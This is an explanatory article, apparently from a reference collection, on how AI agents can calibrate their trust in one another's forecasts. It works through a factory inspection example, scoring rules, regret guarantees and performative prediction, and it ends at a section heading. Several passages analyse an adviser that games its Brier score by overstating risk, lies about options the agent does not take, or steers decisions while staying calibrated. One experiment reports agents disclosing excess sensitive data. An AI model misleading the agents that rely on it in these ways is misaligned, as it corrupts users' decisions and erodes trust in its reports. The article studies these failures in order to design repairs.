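# Trust calibration between AI agents that act on one another's forecasts and recommendations

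## What it is to trust an adviser, and when trust is calibrated

Trust calibration means matching trust to what the trusted party deserves. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on automation, where designers wanted to help the operators of industrial systems decide when to rely on their tools. The same problem now arises between AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a task over several steps and take actions of their own. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes production workflows in which one model consumes, checks or acts on another's output with limited human review.

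The adviser is the agent that issues a forecast or a recommendation. The acting agent receives this advice and decides what to do on behalf of a user, the person or organisation that bears the consequences when it decides badly.

### The inspection case

A maintenance agent looks after a factory's machines. A breakdown costs 100. The agent can order an inspection, which costs 20 and always prevents the breakdown. Each week a forecasting agent tells it the chance that a given machine will break down. The forecasting agent is the adviser, the maintenance agent is the acting agent, and the factory's owner is the user.

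If the chance of a breakdown is *p*, leaving the machine alone costs 100 × *p* on average, while inspecting always costs 20. The two are equal at *p* = 0.2, so the maintenance agent should inspect when the chance exceeds 20%. Weather forecasters call the general form of this rule the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for any user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. The user should act when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. The rule assumes that the user can put numbers on both outcomes and cares only about average expense over many cases. A factory that one breakdown would bankrupt should start inspecting at a lower chance.

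All of this assumes that the stated chance is the real one. If breakdowns follow only 10% of the forecasts of a 30% chance, the maintenance agent pays 20 for an inspection when leaving the machine alone would have cost 10 on average, so it wastes an average of 10 per case. If breakdowns follow 30% of the forecasts of a 10% chance, the agent does not inspect and pays 30 on average, which is 10 more than an inspection would have cost.

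| Forecast | Breakdowns that follow | What the agent does | Average cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | inspects | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 30% | leaves it | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 60% | 40% | inspects | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 15% | leaves it | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The last two rows are also bad forecasts, but they do no harm here because the stated chance and the real one fall on the same side of 20%. The two harmful errors each lose 10 in this example, but their maximum losses differ. A needless inspection wastes at most 20, while a missed one can lose up to 80 if the breakdown was certain.

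### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often an adviser is in fact right on a given kind of question. For yes-or-no answers this is a plain count. A single forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong by itself, so the reliability of a forecaster shows only over many cases, in whether about 30% of such forecasts come true. (Meteorologists, Richardson among them, call forecasts with this property "reliable"; the more usual word elsewhere is "calibrated".)

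Trust is the acting agent's estimate of that reliability, and it can be wrong. In much of the literature, the word means more than an estimate. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that another agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable to it. Jøsang (2009) separates "evaluation trust", a subjective probability that the other party will do what one's welfare depends on, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on that party. The probability is more useful for software, because one can ask whether a language model's estimate of an adviser is accurate without first settling whether language models have attitudes.

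Reliance is what the acting agent does with the advice, whether it follows, checks, discounts or ignores it. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain that runs from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds the wish to save time and reduce workload to these factors, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about. The maintenance agent may likewise believe a forecast of 40% but order nothing because every inspector is busy.

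Experimenters can see reliance but have to infer trust, and many do not distinguish the two. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often a user goes along with an AI's predictions. In the inspection case, that count could be misleading. If the forecast is 15% and the maintenance agent leaves the machine alone, it may have believed the forecast, or it may have ignored it and gone by the factory's usual breakdown rate of 10%, which calls for the same choice. The agent's choice would show which it had done only if the forecast were above 20%.

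Trust and reliance can differ because of the stakes alone. Suppose a second machine's breakdown would cost 500. An inspection still costs 20, so the threshold for inspecting drops to 4%. The forecasting agent gives both machines a 15% chance of breaking down, and the maintenance agent fully believes both forecasts. It should leave the first machine alone (expected loss 15) and inspect the second (expected loss 75). With larger stakes, even a highly reliable adviser's word may be worth checking before anyone acts on it.

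Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models manage this step from estimate to action. They wrote 324 scenarios of three decisions each, in which a model works with an imperfect partner, and fixed every probability and cost so that they could compute the best action exactly. In 36 further pairs of cases, they held the model's earlier actions constant and varied the evidence about the partner or the process behind it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but both choices were the best available in only 97%, 86% and 94% of pairs, respectively. In one scenario, where the model chose a contract with the partner, the cheapest course was to keep the basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet correctly bought more protection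 after a failure than after a success, but they bought too much in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed one after a failure.

On 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the correct probabilities about the partner's state, which removes any error of trust. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. For some models, then, a correct estimate of the partner was not enough to ensure correct decisions. These are small counts from simulated tasks with one response per case, and the weakness is not common to all current models, since GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in all 36 pairs.

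### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, describe two ways of relying badly on automation, misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See trace these failures in part to overtrust, which is trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant, and distrust, which is trusting it less than they warrant.

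More recent work uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out a common definition, in which a user over-relies by accepting incorrect advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. This definition makes reliance easy to score, but it gives wrong results under uncertainty. When the maintenance agent inspects on an accurate forecast of 30%, seven inspections in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary. The definition counts those seven as over-reliance, even though the agent followed the best available rule and saved 10 per case.

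Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common definition on such grounds and replace it. They look only at cases in which the adviser and the decision-maker's own judgement disagree, since agreement leaves nothing to choose. The reliance level is the probability of going with the adviser in those cases:

γ = Pr(final choice = adviser's choice | adviser's choice ≠ own choice)

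They then work out the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises expected payoff. Reliance above that level is over-reliance, and reliance below it is under-reliance.

An agent's reliance level alone does not show whether it followed the adviser in the right cases. Suppose the maintenance agent also makes its own yes-or-no predictions, and in 100 cases they contradict the adviser's. Sixty cases concern new machines, where the adviser is right 80% of the time. The other forty concern old machines, where the maintenance agent is right 80% of the time. Following the adviser only on the new machines gives 80 correct answers and a reliance level of 60%. An agent that always follows the adviser over-relies and gets 56 right. An agent that follows the adviser in 60 cases picked at random has the ideal reliance level but gets only about 51 right, fewer than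 the agent that over-relies. Guo and colleagues call the loss from failing to tell the cases apart discrimination loss, and keep it separate from the loss that comes from relying too much or too little. The two losses also need different remedies, since telling the agent that picks at random to be more sceptical overall would not help it.

Lee and See also set a related requirement for trust itself, called specificity, which is that trust should attach to particular functions and conditions rather than to the whole system. If an adviser is excellent on pumps and poor on conveyor belts, its reliability should be estimated separately for each, because even an accurate overall average would be wrong for both.

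### Calibrated forecasts and calibrated trust

"Calibrated" means different things for an adviser's forecasts and an acting agent's trust, and either can be calibrated without the other. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. Trust is calibrated when it matches the adviser's actual reliability and leads the agent to rely on the adviser to a degree that suits the stakes.

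When the adviser in the earlier example forecasts a 30% chance of a breakdown, one follows only 10% of the time. A maintenance agent that knows this can read "30%" as 10%, leave the machine alone and save the 10 it would have wasted. The agent's trust is then accurate, even though the forecasts are as badly calibrated as before. Richardson recommends this kind of relabelling for weather forecasts, after which users can take the corrected probabilities at face value. An agent can also place too little trust in a perfectly calibrated adviser. It might treat a forecast of 30% as 15%, skip the inspection and lose 10 per case through its own fault.

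A second way to correct is to leave the forecasts alone and move the threshold. If an adviser always states double the real chance, the maintenance agent can inspect above 40% instead of 20%. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* presents a method for finding the best threshold for a forecast system of any quality, and claims that this removes the need to calibrate. In the inspection case, that is true only if higher forecasts go with more frequent breakdowns. No threshold works for an adviser with both faults from the start of this section, whose 30% means 10% and whose 10% means 30%, because the agent should inspect when the forecast is 10% and not when it is 30%. Re-labelling the forecasts works even for this adviser. Both corrections need a record of what followed earlier forecasts, and both stop working if the adviser changes.

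### What a recommendation hides

A forecast gives a probability and leaves the decision to the acting agent. A recommendation names an action, such as "inspect this machine", and need not include a probability. The adviser has already combined a probability with some view of the costs to choose that action, and the acting agent sees neither.

Suppose an inspection costs 20 and a breakdown costs the maintenance agent 100, but the adviser assumes a breakdown costs 1,000. Its threshold is then 2%, so it will recommend inspecting a machine with a 3% chance of failure. An agent that follows the recommendation spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of 3, even if the adviser estimated the chance of failure perfectly. Following a recommendation therefore requires trust in both the adviser's knowledge and its idea of what the user stands to lose. Lee and See allow for both by listing performance, which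 is what the system achieves, and purpose, which is what its designers meant it for, as separate bases of trust.

An agent that knows its adviser's threshold may still be unable to use the recommendation. Suppose the adviser's threshold is 20%, which is right for most of the factory, and consider again the machine whose breakdown costs 500. "Leave it" then means only that the chance of a breakdown is below 20%. If breakdowns follow 6% of such recommendations, the maintenance agent should inspect anyway, since its threshold for this machine is 4%. It should therefore inspect whichever recommendation it gets, so the advice is worthless to it. A forecast would have let it skip the inspection when the chance was 1% or 2%.

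Richardson measured this effect in five-day weather forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day for the winter of 2001–02, expressing their value as a share of what perfect forecasts would have saved the user. A single yes-or-no forecast gave up to 40% of that saving to users whose ratio of cost to loss was near 0.3. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing from it. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, provided that each chose a threshold to suit their own costs. Part of the gain came from basing the probabilities on many runs of the weather model, whereas the yes-or-no forecast used only one. But when Richardson turned the same probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts at one fixed threshold, the range of users who benefited narrowed again. Ratios below 0.2 matter in practice, since the studies he cites found 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for winter road-gritting.

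If the adviser knows the user's costs and applies them honestly, the recommendation "inspect" still contains everything the decision requires. But the acting agent cannot tell from the recommendation whether the adviser does both.

### Trust in advice and permission to act

An agent's good record of forecasting breakdowns is a reason to act on its next forecast, but not to give it the factory's payroll data or the password to its ordering system. Permission is authority over resources, and its limits can be unrelated to accuracy. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several such limits for AI agents, including expiry at a set time, restriction to a given region, and a requirement for approval from more than one party. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise lists the transfer of authority and the means of establishing trust as separate parts of delegating a task.

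Many multi-agent systems do not distinguish between accepting an agent's claims and giving it authority. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) use "trust" to cover how readily one agent accepts another's claims, what it authorises the other to see or do, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. In their experiments, one agent held sensitive data and another asked for help with a task that needed only a little of it, such as calculating a total payroll figure. They set the first agent's trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and counted how often it disclosed more than the task required. Over 19 scenarios in one software framework, the share of exchanges with excess disclosure rose from 5% at the lowest setting to 41% at the highest for a GPT model, and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B. More tasks also succeeded at the higher settings.

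Xu and colleagues defined the trust setting so that raising it loosened the rules for refusing requests and called for more detailed answers. More disclosure would be expected from those changes alone, so these figures do not show that believing an adviser makes an agent leak data. The experiment does show the drawback of using one setting to control both belief and access. One of their remedies limits access directly by splitting the sensitive data among several agents so that no single agent can disclose all of it. With Llama-3-8B, this cut excess disclosure at the highest trust setting from 71% to 38%, but at the lowest setting the rate rose from 5% to 15%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the extra messages that splitting requires.

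## What a calibrated forecast guarantees to the agent that acts on it

Calibration error measures how far an adviser's forecasts are from matching frequencies. To compute it, one groups the forecasts by the probability they state. If the adviser stated the probability *p* on n(p) occasions and the event followed on m(p) of them, perfect calibration would make m(p) equal to p × n(p). The calibration error adds up the gaps over every value of *p* that the adviser used:

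calibration error = Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses this total. Other papers divide it by the number of forecasts and call the result the expected calibration error.

Suppose three forecasting agents each assess the same 1,000 cases in the factory, where a case is one machine in one week. Without inspections, 100 of these cases would end in a breakdown. Suppose also that everyone learns afterwards which cases those were, even where an inspection prevented the breakdown. This last assumption is unrealistic, and dropping it matters a great deal.

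| Adviser | Forecasts | Breakdowns without inspection | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost to an agent that believes the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 10% in all 1,000 cases | 100 | 0 | 0.090 | 10,000 |
| Informative | 5% in 800 cases, 30% in 200 | 40 and 60 | 0 | 0.080 | 8,000 |
| Alarmist | 25% in 800 cases, 50% in 200 | 40 and 60 | 200 | 0.120 | 20,000 |

The base-rate adviser is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it tells the maintenance agent only how often machines break down in general. In an extreme example from *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024), it rains every day in the first half of a period and never in the second. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% throughout the first half and 0% throughout the second.

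The Brier score, in the table's fifth column, takes informativeness into account as well. It is the average of (p − x)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Within a group of cases that share the forecast *p* and in which the event happens with frequency *q*, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. It is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so an adviser who believes the chance is *q* expects the best score from saying so. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the Brier score is one of infinitely many. The second term is the uncertainty that remains within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals b(1 − b), where *b* is the base rate, minus the average of (q − b)², which measures how far the groups differ from one another. The whole score therefore splits into

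Brier score = b(1 − b) + miscalibration − informativeness

For the informative adviser this is 0.09 + 0 − 0.01, and for the alarmist it is 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.01. The alarmist separates risky machines from safe ones as well as the informative adviser does. It scores worse than the base-rate adviser only because its probabilities are 20 percentage points too high. An agent that treated the alarmist's 25% as 5% and its 50% as 30% would again pay 8,000.

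### Why an agent can take calibrated forecasts at face value

When forecasts are calibrated, the action with the lowest average loss at a 30% chance also has the lowest average loss across the cases given a 30% forecast. The same holds for every other forecast value, so the agent could not have improved its choices by consistently treating one value as if it were another.

Two common ways to express this are external regret and swap regret, which Roth and Shi (2024) define in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*. External regret compares what the agent did with the best single action, repeated every time. Swap regret compares it with the best rule of the form "wherever I took this action, I should have taken that one", with a separate replacement allowed for each action. Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that an agent has no swap regret if it always takes the best action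 for a calibrated forecast. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that, conversely, forecasts are calibrated if no agent would have swap regret, whatever its payoffs.

With the informative adviser, the maintenance agent leaves the machine alone in 800 cases and inspects it in the other 200. The 40 breakdowns among the 800 cost 4,000, while inspecting in all of those cases would have cost 16,000. The 200 inspections also cost 4,000, and without them 60 breakdowns would have cost 6,000. Switching the action in either group would therefore have raised the agent's costs. If each breakdown cost 500, the agent's threshold would be 4% and it would inspect every time. This would also be the right choice, because inspecting in the 800 safer cases would cost 16,000 and leaving the machine alone would cost 20,000. The adviser does not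 need to know the agent's costs in either scenario.

With the base-rate adviser, the agent also has no swap regret, and its total cost is 10,000. Having no swap regret means that the agent made the best use of the forecasts it had, but it does not measure how good those forecasts were.

With only two actions, an agent that has swap regret always has external regret too, so an example of swap regret alone needs a third action. Suppose the agent can also order a remote check, which costs 5 and prevents half of all breakdowns. The best choice is then to leave the machine alone when the chance of a breakdown is below 10%, check it remotely between 10% and 30%, and inspect it above 30%. An adviser correctly forecasts 5% in 800 cases, but forecasts 40% in another 200, of which only 50 (25%) would end in a breakdown. The agent pays 4,000 for breakdowns in the first group and 4,000 for inspections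 in the second. The best single action, leaving every machine alone, would have cost 9,000, so the agent has no external regret. But replacing each inspection with a remote check would have cut the cost of the second group to 3,500, with 1,000 for the checks and 2,500 for the breakdowns they failed to prevent. The agent therefore has a swap regret of 500, all of it caused by the adviser's overstated 40% forecast.

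### Why one good score does not protect every agent

An agent can do worse by following an adviser with a good Brier score than by ignoring it. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example, which can be adapted to the factory. Suppose half of a group of machines will break down. The adviser forecasts either 0% or 100% for each machine and is right 80% of the time, both for machines that will break down and for those that will not. Its Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting the base rate of 50%. If a breakdown costs 200 and an inspection costs 20, the agent should inspect any machine with more than a 10% chance of breaking down. Using the base rate alone, it would inspect every machine at a cost of 20 each. If it follows the adviser, it inspects only half the machines, and 20% of the others break down. Averaged over all the machines, it pays 10 for inspections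 and 20 for breakdowns, which is 10 more per machine than if it had ignored the adviser.

The Brier score fails here because it combines the losses of many agents. An agent's loss, written as a function of the forecast and the outcome, is a proper scoring rule. For an agent with two actions, the forecast affects the score only by falling above or below the agent's threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of such threshold rules. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, so gains for agents with thresholds near 50% can outweigh losses for an agent with a threshold of 10%. Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because for any single bounded proper rule, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that do no worse than the base rate under that rule but much worse than it under another.

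Calibration limits the regret of all these agents at once. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an agent that believes the forecasts has external regret of at most four times the calibration error.

### How quickly an adviser can become calibrated

An adviser can achieve these guarantees without knowing the true chances. In the worst case, an adversary knows the adviser's method and picks each outcome to make its forecasts look bad. A deterministic adviser fails in this case because, as Hu and Wu (2024) explain in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, the adversary can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or less and not happen otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an adviser can avoid this failure by choosing its forecasts partly at random, provided that the adversary cannot see the chosen forecast before it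 fixes the outcome.

Their method has a calibration error of about T^(2/3) after T forecasts. The exponent comes from a trade-off between two errors, which *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) balances through the number of permitted forecast values. If the adviser uses *m* evenly spaced values, rounding adds an error of about T/m. Each value is used about T/m times, so chance shifts the number of events that follow it by about √(T/m), and these shifts add up to about √(mT) over all *m* values. The two errors are about equal when *m* is about T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3).

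Dagan and colleagues were the first to improve on that rate in more than two decades, though they did not work out by how much. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than T^0.544. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit exponent below two-thirds, about 0.663. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 forecasts give an error of 464 at the old rate and 448 at the new one, while the lower bound is 150. The best possible rate is still unknown, but it is worse than √T, the usual rate for an agent that learns directly from outcomes. At that rate, the error would be 100.

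Calibration is much harder when there are many possible outcomes. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites results showing that the number of forecasts needed can grow exponentially with the accuracy required.

### Cheaper guarantees for every acting agent

An adviser's forecasts can limit the regret of every agent that acts on them, even if they aren't fully calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the largest external regret that any agent with bounded payoffs would have from believing the forecasts. They give a method that keeps this error to about √T over T forecasts of yes-or-no events, which is below the lower bound for calibration error. For events with K possible outcomes, Luo and colleagues later achieved √(KT), the best possible in the worst case.

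That rate is slower than necessary for some agents. When losses vary smoothly with the forecast, as the Brier score does, an adviser can hold regret to about log T by forecasting the average of past outcomes. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier U-calibration methods have a regret of about √T even for these agents. Its method achieves log T for smooth losses and, up to logarithmic factors, √T for all other bounded losses.

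U-calibration controls only external regret, so it would not have revealed the overstated 40% in the example with remote checks. Roth and Shi control swap regret, using the fact that an agent does not act on every distinction in the forecasts. Calibration error counts a gap at 31% and an opposite gap at 32% separately, but the maintenance agent inspects at both values, so the gaps cancel out for it. Only the net error over its whole inspection range can cause regret. Roth and Shi therefore require forecasts to be right on average over every range in which some agent would take a single action. For yes-or-no events, this gives every agent a swap regret of about √T times its number of actions.

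Their results were weaker for more complex forecasts. The rate was T^(5/8) for two-dimensional forecasts, such as the chances of three possible outcomes. In higher dimensions it was T^(2/3), assuming that agents respond smoothly, shifting gradually between actions as the forecast changes. In *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026) reach about √(kT) in two dimensions for an agent with *k* actions. In *d* dimensions they reach about d√(kT) without the smoothness assumption, but the adviser must know a limit on *k* and the computation takes much longer. They also argue that some dependence on *k* is probably unavoidable, because removing it would bring a breakthrough on the calibration problem.

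For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu removed the dependence on the number of actions. Their measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, is the most an agent could have gained, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, if the adviser had replaced each stated probability with how often the event occurred when that probability was given. It is stricter than swap regret. Suppose an adviser says 25% in 50 cases, none of which would end in a breakdown, and 75% in 50 cases, all of which would. The maintenance agent inspects every time and pays 2,000. Its external and swap regret are both zero, since leaving every machine alone would cost 5,000. But an agent that read 25% as 0% and 75% as 100% would have paid only 1,000. Hu and Wu use the same forecasts to show that the U-calibration error can be zero even when an adviser is plainly miscalibrated.

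But ordinary calibration error often overstates the harm. In another of Hu and Wu's examples, an adviser says 40% when the frequency is 20% and 60% when it is 80%. Every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing. Their method uses such cases to keep the total loss to about √T × log T.

| Guarantee for yes-or-no events | What it limits for every acting agent | Best known growth over T forecasts |
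|---|---|---|
| Low calibration error | Swap regret | Between T^0.544 and T^0.663 |
| Low U-calibration error | External regret | √T |
| Roth and Shi's forecasts | Swap regret | √T × number of actions, apart from logarithmic factors |
| Low Calibration Decision Loss | Gain from relabelling each forecast, and so also swap regret | √T × log T |

### Checking the guarantee on a finite record

An agent that did not build its adviser can judge these properties only from the adviser's record. Bairaktari and colleagues show that the Calibration Decision Loss can mislead on any such record, however long. In their example, a perfectly calibrated adviser makes forecasts spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds, with no two exactly alike. With hindsight, one can map each forecast to the single outcome that followed it and seem to gain a great deal. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9,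 although the true loss is zero. By the same argument, no measure can both limit the regret of an agent that acts on exact forecasts and shrink towards zero on the records of calibrated advisers.

In their solution, the agent randomly rounds each forecast up or down to a coarse grid before using it, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. On a grid of eighths, 22.5% becomes 25% four times in five and 12.5% otherwise. The measure they propose, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, applies the same rounding and uses a grid on which the rounding error is about as large as the measured loss. An agent that rounds this way has an average swap regret of at most four times the true value of the measure. Rounding can itself cause a small loss. When 22.5% becomes 12.5%, the maintenance agent skips a worthwhile inspection and loses 2.5 on average.

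For calibrated advisers, the error in estimating this measure from T forecasts shrinks roughly as log T/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/3) for the best earlier measures that gave the same protection. If the constants are equal, the new rate is smaller only after about 24 million forecasts, so the formulas alone do not favour the measure for a record of a few thousand. However, Bairaktari and colleagues report experiments in which its estimates varied least in most settings. It also still tracked regret when the best relabelling reversed the order of the forecasts, as it does when an adviser's 30% means 10% and its 10% means 30%. A rival measure that considers only order-preserving relabellings stopped tracking regret in such cases.

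### Good averages can hide bad forecasts

These guarantees concern totals over many forecasts. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 pumps and 100 conveyor belts a 30% chance of breaking down, and 10 of the pumps and 50 of the belts would break down without inspection. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 machines would fail. The maintenance agent inspects them all for 4,000 and has no swap regret, because inspecting none would cost 6,000. But an agent that can tell pumps from belts could inspect only the belts for a total cost of 3,000, including 1,000 for the pumps that broke down. Swap regret doesn't include this loss because it compares the agent's choices only with alternatives that change all the inspections together.

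The same figures could arise over time with one type of machine, if 10% of the cases given a 30% chance of failure failed in the first half of the year and 50% in the second. The agent would then overspend for six months while relying on an adviser whose forecasts were perfectly calibrated over the year. An adviser with its own interests could even choose which cases to group under one forecast, and so steer the agent's decisions while staying calibrated.

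Multicalibration is a stronger standard that requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many listed subgroups. Checking for it would reveal the difference between pumps and belts if the subgroups included machine types, but could still miss a distinction that nobody listed.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

The example so far has assumed that everyone knows which machines would have broken down without an inspection. In a real factory, the maintenance agent gets a forecast of 60%, orders an inspection, and sees no breakdown. After 100 such forecasts, the record shows no breakdowns, even if 60 of the machines would have broken down without an inspection. The adviser's Brier score is then 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

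Relabelling the forecasts to match the record, which works well for weather, would be a costly mistake here. The agent would conclude that a 60% forecast means a 0% chance of breakdown and stop inspecting. Over the next 100 cases, it would pay 6,000 for breakdowns instead of 2,000 for inspections. The record would then support the original 60%, so the agent would resume inspections, and the forecasts would start to look wrong again.

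The adviser cannot avoid this by choosing a different number, because no single probability is correct. If it says anything above 20%, the agent inspects the machine and nothing breaks. If it says 20% or less, the agent does not inspect, and the machine breaks down 60% of the time. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them. The theorems about calibration against an adversary do not help either, since they require that the outcome be fixed without knowledge of the forecast, and here the agent acts on the forecast.

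Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a university that predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives them extra help. Perdomo and colleagues also described performative stability, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains as a forecast that is calibrated against the outcomes of acting on it. Such a forecast sometimes exists. Suppose inspections prevented only half of all breakdowns, so that an inspection would be worth 20 only if the chance of a breakdown without it were above 40%. A machine that would break down 90% of the time if left alone could get a forecast of 45%. The agent would then inspect it, and it would break down 45% of the time. The forecast would be stable, but anyone who took it as the risk without an inspection would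 have half the true figure.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recalibrates a model in steps as its predictions change the outcomes, keeping a chosen measure of risk within limits throughout. That would guard against large swings like the one between inspecting every machine and inspecting none. The maintenance agent would still not know the risk under each of its options, which it needs.

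A conditional forecast supplies those numbers. The adviser says "60% if you leave it, 0% if you inspect it", and the agent compares an expected loss of 60 with an inspection cost of 20. Neither percentage depends on what the agent then does, so both can be correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only which variables affect which, correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the agent's action. If the machine's operator also hears the forecast and runs the machine more gently, the chance under "leave it" again depends on what the adviser said.

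Conditional forecasts still have a serious weakness, because the agent sees only the result of the option it takes. If it inspects the machine, it never learns whether the chance of a breakdown without inspection was 30%, 60% or 90%. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about the options the agent might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the others. An adviser could go on for years overstating the risk of leaving machines alone, because each inspection it prompted would prevent the agent from seeing what would have happened without one.

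### What scoring rules can repair

Performative forecasts also give the adviser a reason to mislead. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of breaking down if left alone, and the factory rewards the adviser for a low Brier score. If the adviser honestly says 10%, the agent leaves the machine alone and the expected penalty is 0.09. If it says 21%, the agent inspects, nothing breaks, and the penalty is 0.044. Conditional forecasts strengthen the incentive, because the adviser can say "30% if you leave it, 0% if you inspect it" and receive no penalty when the agent inspects. Either lie raises the factory's average cost in this example from 10 to 20.

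The problem is visible in the formula for the Brier score. For a group of cases that all receive the forecast p, and in which the event occurs with frequency q, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Normally an adviser can change only the first term. When its forecast decides the action, it can also shrink the second term by steering the agent towards the option with the most predictable result. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this problem in general.

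One of their repairs drops the second term and scores only the distance between the forecast and the frequency it brings about. Estimating that distance takes two independent outcomes. If two similar machines get the same forecast *p* and the same treatment, and their outcomes are x₁ and x₂, then (p − x₁)(p − x₂) equals (p − q)² on average. An honest forecast of 10% then has an expected penalty of zero, while a forecast of 21% has one of 0.044, so the adviser no longer gains by exaggerating. However, a conditional forecast that is false only about the option the agent does not take also gets zero, so the adviser has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about that option.

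The other repair, which Oesterheld and Conitzer studied in 2020, ties the adviser's reward to the user's results. An adviser whose reward falls as the factory's costs rise would not provoke a needless inspection. But it would be indifferent between forecasting 10% and 15%, since both lead to the same action. Boeken and colleagues remove this indifference by adding a proper scoring rule, scaled so that the adviser cannot gain more from a better score than it loses from a worse decision. The factory must be able to measure its costs and let the adviser share in them, which may be hard to arrange when the adviser is another company's agent.

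Forecasts for the options not taken are the hardest to repair. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring rules generally cannot make honest forecasts for these options the adviser's only best choice. In work from 2011 and 2014, Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder avoided this problem by having the decision-maker randomise. The maintenance agent might leave a machine alone in 5% of the cases where it would normally inspect, and multiply the adviser's score in those cases by 20. Each option then contributes its full score on average, whichever one the agent prefers, so the adviser cannot improve its expected score by steering the agent's choice.

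The agent has to take the worse action on purpose to get this information. For machines with a 60% chance of breaking down, leaving one alone costs 40 more on average than inspecting it, so leaving 5% of them alone adds 2 to the average cost per case. If a breakdown cost 10,000, the same experiment would add 299. The scores also become noisy, because each breakdown among the machines left alone counts twenty times.

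## How far the stated confidence of language models can be believed

When an adviser is a language model, a confidence figure such as 90% can come from several sources, and they measure different things.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

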